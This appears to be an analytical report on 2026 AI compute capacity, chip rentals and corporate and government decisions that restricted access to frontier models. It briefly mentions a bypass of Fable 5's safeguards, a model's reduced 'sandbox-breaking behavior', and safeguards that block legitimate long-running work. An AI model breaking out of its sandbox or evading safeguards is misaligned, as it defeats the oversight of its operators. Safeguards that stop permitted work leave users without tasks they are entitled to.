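Fourfold growth in computing capacity looks realistic for 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computation this year, triple its 2025 figure, and newer chips provide more computation per dollar. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by December. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year before that.

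Once the leaders run out of room, further growth depends on how much the industry can build. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI equipment to more than double every year. Spending has recently been rising that fast. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five hyperscalers' capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% on a year earlier. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle are now spending more than their operations bring in, so they need outside money to continue and are unlikely to be able to double their spending for several more years.

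Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by July, so the current pace may partly reflect a gap between products.

### Is there enough capacity?

Epoch AI has also used its calibrated serving model to estimate how many tokens the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. These chips made up about 40% of world capacity. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion from prompts of 25,000, and 500 million from prompts of 128,000.

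Demand is much harder to measure. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. That figure probably includes prompts. If one token in nine is output, as with the 8,000-token prompts, demand is about 570 million output tokens a second, less than 3% of what the chips could produce.

The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If all the daily users ran coding agents as intensively as Meta's employees do, or spent the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000-token prompts, that is 0.4 to 8 times the estimated supply.

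The top of that range is too high for present demand because it assumes everyone routinely spends up to one company's limit. The supply figure for long prompts is also too low, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas an agent can reuse most of its prompt from cache. Both corrections make a shortage look less likely than it does in the raw comparison.

However, demand appears to be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI expects capacity at a fixed model size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while Google's token count and Exponential View's total have both grown about tenfold a year. At those rates, a 35-fold surplus would disappear in a little over three years, and a twofold surplus in about eight months.

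Nobody knows whether the tenfold figure would hold for large models at constant prices. Tokens have become cheaper, customers have moved to smaller models, and agents resend the same text repeatedly. All three raise token counts much faster than they raise the work chips have to do. The tenfold figure therefore probably overstates growth in demand for chips, but it isn't clear by how much.

Epoch AI's newer index for agents gives a higher estimate of supply. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By that measure, the total capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, provided 73% of this capacity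 but only half of the world's arithmetic capacity. One GB300 counts as eight H200s, an upgraded version of the H100.

Ownership shares measured in H100-equivalents are therefore a poor guide to who can serve agents. A company with many older chips has less capacity for that work than its share suggests. The index measures the hardware's potential performance, and actual performance can be lower. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed.

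Growth will probably slow, because the step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform is 2.2-fold on the same index, compared with eightfold for the previous step. Other suppliers might make up some of the difference. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. It shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

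### Renting from rivals

Rental prices suggest that large customers were already struggling to find chips in the spring. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic reportedly increased its spending on computation from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

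Part of that money went to a competitor. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built to train Grok, and part of the larger Colossus 2. It pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month. A year's rent at that rate is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computation in 2025. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

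Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis's surveys found prices of $3.30 to $3.96 an hour for Blackwell chips, which Google is presumably getting. The comparison is rough, because the surveys covered multi-year contracts and the SpaceX deal may include other services. But a threefold difference is hard to explain unless Google badly wanted a large block of chips quickly.

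Meta has signed deals to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. These companies compete in selling models, but all seem willing to rent out chips to competitors when the price is high enough.

### Which countries have the chips

Understanding AI cites Epoch AI's estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and that the share is growing. Location and ownership can differ, because American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad.

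China's total is unusually uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's sales while it could legally export them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have bought the equivalent of 400,000 H100s from Nvidia through official channels since 2022. Smugglers brought in the equivalent of a further 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in those two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

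Official and smuggled chips together come to 700,000 to 2 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Chinese firms also use Huawei's chips and, as of early 2026, can legally rent American ones abroad. Even so, many developers share the total, and chips that are serving users can't be used for training. This fits Heim's argument that China can produce excellent models more easily than it can run them for everyone who wants them.

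Other countries mostly have much less. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to what it calls sovereign AI, computing that a country builds to depend less on foreign suppliers. The main buyers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. A few racks are enough to serve an open-weight model efficiently, so these countries can run good models domestically long before they can train a frontier model.

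### Who gains when chips are scarce

Owners earn money by renting out their chips. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI are together worth $2.3 billion a month, or about $28 billion a year. The deals suggest that owning chips isn't enough to make a laboratory a leading one. SpaceXAI owned most of the chips it used and Anthropic owned almost none, yet Anthropic could afford to take over SpaceXAI's data centre. SpaceX apparently expects to earn more by renting those chips out than by using them for its own models.

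Anthropic and OpenAI gain capability because they can outbid nearly everyone else for whatever computing capacity becomes available. Their multi-year contracts, which typically last five years in OpenAI's case, protect them from later price rises and from a provider deciding to stop renting to them. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms.

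Small hosts without long contracts lose when costs rise. Crusoe's estimated margin on DeepSeek-R1's output tokens was up to 45%. If a host with the same prices and costs saw its costs rise by 30%, that margin would fall to about 29%. The host can't pass on much of the increase if larger competitors have locked in cheaper chips. Customers lose too, although Epoch AI expects most of them to move to smaller models that soon match today's best, and the largest models to be used only for work that justifies a high price.

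So scarcity mainly benefits the rich laboratories, and chip owners are paid well for helping them. It doesn't help the small firms that Ord expected to find room in the market. This conclusion depends on demand staying strong. If demand falls, laboratories will owe years of rent on chips they don't need, and small hosts will be able to rent chips cheaply.

The distinction between laboratories and owners may not last. On a September call with investors, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, predicted that the laboratories would end up running their own data centres, as hyperscalers do. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom sells chips to both laboratories, so its forecast isn't neutral.

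The laboratories are spreading these commitments over several chip makers. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports a J.P. Morgan tally of their announced deals for 2026 and later, which total about 44 gigawatts. Nvidia has 28% of that capacity, Broadcom 23%, AMD 18%, Amazon 16% and Google 14%. Much of it doesn't exist yet, and some may never be built. If most of it is built, Nvidia will have less power to set prices, and the laboratories that train the best models will control far more of the chips that run them.

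## The record of decisions that limited access

Whoever holds the weights or the chips can refuse to share them. Companies and governments did so several times in 2026, and the same three questions apply to each: who could make the decision, who lost access, and what they could use instead.

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Who lost access | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions | Developer (OpenAI) | Everyone outside a small group of testers | Ordinary Astra, or an older specialised model for approved defenders |
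| Selling one model as Fable and Mythos | Developer (Anthropic) | Customers Anthropic hasn't vetted, for some hacking and biology tasks | Anthropic's Opus models |
| Barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | All users, for up to 19 days | Other Claude models and rival companies' models |
| Moving Fable 5 from subscriptions to paid credits | Developer (Anthropic) | Subscribers who wouldn't pay extra | Models their plan still covered |
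| Delaying GLM-5.3's weights | Developer (Z.ai) | Hosts and people who run models themselves | GLM-5.2, already public |
| Considering curbs on Chinese open-weight models | US government | Few people so far | – |

This list is skewed towards decisions that made the news. A researcher has little reason to announce that a developer rejected their application, and a customer who gets slower answers may never notice. Most of the details also come from the companies that made the decisions. Six cases can show that a company or government has a certain power, but not how often anyone uses it.

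### One set of weights, two levels of access

OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top grade, Critical, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

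OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and released it with software that screens for misuse and stricter rules for accounts it considered risky. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work.

Other defenders had to wait for access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. OpenAI had divided the programme into two tiers in August, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the Blue tier gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking safeguards. The Red tier gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that responded to 95% of advanced security requests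 in testing.

Approved defenders therefore had a good substitute while they waited. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the substitute's successor on 5 November. Defenders without approval could use only ordinary Astra, other companies' models or open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task running through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, would stop.

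OpenAI had a safety reason for choosing its testers carefully, but it also has a financial interest. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The August changes to Daybreak let firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build OpenAI's models into their own security products. OpenAI's decisions about which defenders to trust therefore help determine which security firms can sell the best AI tools. A firm left out would be in much the same position as the rivals in Besanson and Celani's bottleneck argument, even if OpenAI had good reasons to exclude it.

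Anthropic makes a similar division but gives each version its own name. It first did so in June, when it launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the September versions are also the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws but can't write code to exploit them. Software redirects requests for exploit code, simulated break-ins and biology research to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

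Customers whose requests Anthropic redirects still get an answer, but from a weaker model. The loss is small across a broad set of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The difference matters more to security teams. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a test on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mythos therefore missed about 190 and Opus about 340. Fable customers are worse off than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic sends their blocked security requests to the older Opus 4.8.

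The restricted version doesn't keep its lead for long, even among Anthropic's own models. On the same test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, three points below Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later. Users who want Opus 5.5 with reduced safeguards don't have to wait for a new model, but they still need Anthropic's approval.

Anthropic has narrowed the restrictions with each version. It expected Claude Code, its programming tool, to trigger the security safeguards about 60% less often with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Together, these reductions would leave about a sixth of the number under Fable 5. This estimate is rough because the comparisons cover different products and both come from Anthropic.

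Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but customers must pass vetting to use it directly. Organisations can apply through verification programmes for security and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A rich customer who fails the vetting therefore gets less than a poor one who passes, whereas Ord's theory predicts that richer users will get more from the same weights. Without passing the vetting, anyone with a Claude Enterprise account can still have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security, which gives them the model's findings without letting them direct it freely.

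Nationality has also limited access. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to add foreign ones. The government had shown in June that it could require such limits.

### An order that switched off a model for everyone

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users.

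The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed how much this mattered, saying the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. This is one side's account, and Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence. If the account is right, the order removed a widely used product but took little capability away from attackers.

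Amazon, a cloud provider that resells Claude and also builds its own models, may have prompted the order. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team told the White House about the problem. Such a warning could reflect a real concern, but the case shows that a firm at one layer can affect a developer's business through the government as well as through a contract.

Customers weren't protected by having several sellers, because Amazon and Microsoft both depended on Anthropic for Fable 5, and Anthropic had to comply with the order. Customers could switch to other Claude models, which the order didn't affect, or to a competitor such as OpenAI.

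Two weeks after the order, Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5, the more powerful version, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed barred. Clearing Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

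In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers, which would make the order less disruptive for Americans and perhaps easier to issue.

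The government also influenced releases less formally. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House didn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if developers treat a government request as an instruction.

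### Rationing by price and by waiting

A developer that is short of chips can limit access without refusing anyone. It can lower usage limits at busy times, delay a release for some customers, drop a product or charge more, and the heaviest users will cut back.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at no extra cost to subscribers until 22 June, after which they would have to buy usage credits. At the launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a reasoning answer of 8,700 tokens cost about 44 cents, so $20 of credits would buy about 46 of them. That is enough for occasional hard questions but not for working with the model all day.

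Anthropic was looking for chips that summer, since it was renting an entire data centre from the company that makes Grok. But a developer with spare chips might also want heavy users to pay more, so it is hard to tell rationing from ordinary pricing by the price terms alone.

Some prices later fell. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of rereading cached text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. For an agent that rereads 128,000 cached tokens at each of 100 steps, this lowered the cache charge from $12.80 to $3.20. The premium for faster output also fell. Fable 5.2's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster for twice the normal price, whereas Anthropic had charged at least six times the normal price for a similar speed-up on Opus 4.6.

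Providers also ration access by making users wait. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released Astra in stages, so paying ChatGPT users didn't get it at once. Independent hosts often ration access through failed requests, but a gateway can send those requests to another host with the same weights. Users of a closed model have at most a few authorised clouds to fall back on.

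### What an open-weight developer can still withhold

A developer can't recall released weights because they are ordinary files, and each copy runs without contacting the developer. Taking them off its own site doesn't affect the copies people already have. The developer can still withhold the next model's weights.

A developer can also attach conditions to the model files it releases. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in 2024 under a research licence that allows non-commercial use, and companies must buy a separate licence for commercial use. Meta's licence for its Llama models lets most companies host them freely, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out has to ask permission, which Meta can refuse. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model.

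These terms restrict hosts much more than individuals. A host advertises what it serves and has enough money to be worth suing, while a developer would struggle to discover that someone was running a model at home. A licence that forbids commercial hosting therefore removes the price competition that makes open weights useful to people without their own hardware. Hosts usually respond by serving a similar model with a more permissive licence, and several such models were available in 2026.

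Withholding a model's weights altogether, as Meta did with Muse Spark, limits access more than delaying their release. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was evidently temporary, since Epoch AI was ranking the model among open-weight models by October.

In the meantime, hosts still had GLM-5.2, which shares GLM-5.3's base model, but they lacked the means to repeat Z.ai's post-training. A host needs some of a developer's resources to improve an old model by itself, so control over a released model is worth less as the model ages.

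Closed developers can also make the next open-weight model harder to build by obstructing distillation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, a well-known way to extract that thinking. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic announced further defences in October, after what the company described as industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude. These measures mainly affect rival developers, but Anthropic acknowledged that they would also affect a small number of customers' integrations.

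### The American debate over Chinese weights

By July 2026, most of the best open-weight models came from China, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had matched leading American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, relaying New York Times reporting, says officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist of the developers and a ban on American cloud providers doing business with them. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

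None of these options would have deleted existing copies of the models. Sanctions or a blacklist would mainly have made it harder for American firms to deal with the developers, such as by paying for their services. A ban on cloud companies' dealings with Moonshot might not have covered an American host that had already downloaded Kimi K3, because the host needs nothing further from Moonshot. American hosts serve a large part of the traffic on Chinese models, so much of the use would have continued unless the government had also told hosts to stop.

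Companies' positions largely followed their business interests. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed them. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to those models on their clouds. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that OpenAI also signed an open letter against regulating open weights. OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework.

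There was also a security argument for a ban, but it was weak in July because Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading Western models on hacking benchmarks. A ban then would have been a precaution against a later model.

The administration backed away from broad restrictions. On 4 August it told American developers that its new voluntary safety-testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exemption would last "at least for now". By mid-October, Zhou writes, the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, in response to the distillation claims. The restrictions on Chinese models were procurement bans, and American developers added technical defences against copying.

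Under the exemption, the government reviews closed models, which a developer can change or withdraw after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Review before release is more useful for open-weight models. But the government can't make a Chinese developer submit a model early, and it can still test the weights once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

### The site where people download weights

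Most people get open weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers post their models. In September, TNW reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. The purchase did not limit anyone's access, but it gave Nvidia influence over distribution in addition to its power over chips.

The new owner could remove a model, charge for downloads or promote some models over others. Anyone who already had the files would be unaffected. Others would need another source, and a developer that wants people to use its model can post the files on its own site or another platform. Distributing a model as large as Kimi K3 costs a significant amount, though far less than the hardware needed to run it.

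Nvidia has little reason to make open models scarce, because people need chips to run them, and it had just campaigned against restricting them. It has more reason to favour its own hardware. Hosts that use AMD's chips already have to wait for engineers to adapt new models to those chips. If the main download site offered versions tuned for Nvidia's chips first, everyone could still download the weights for free, but hosts with other hardware would wait longer to run them cheaply.
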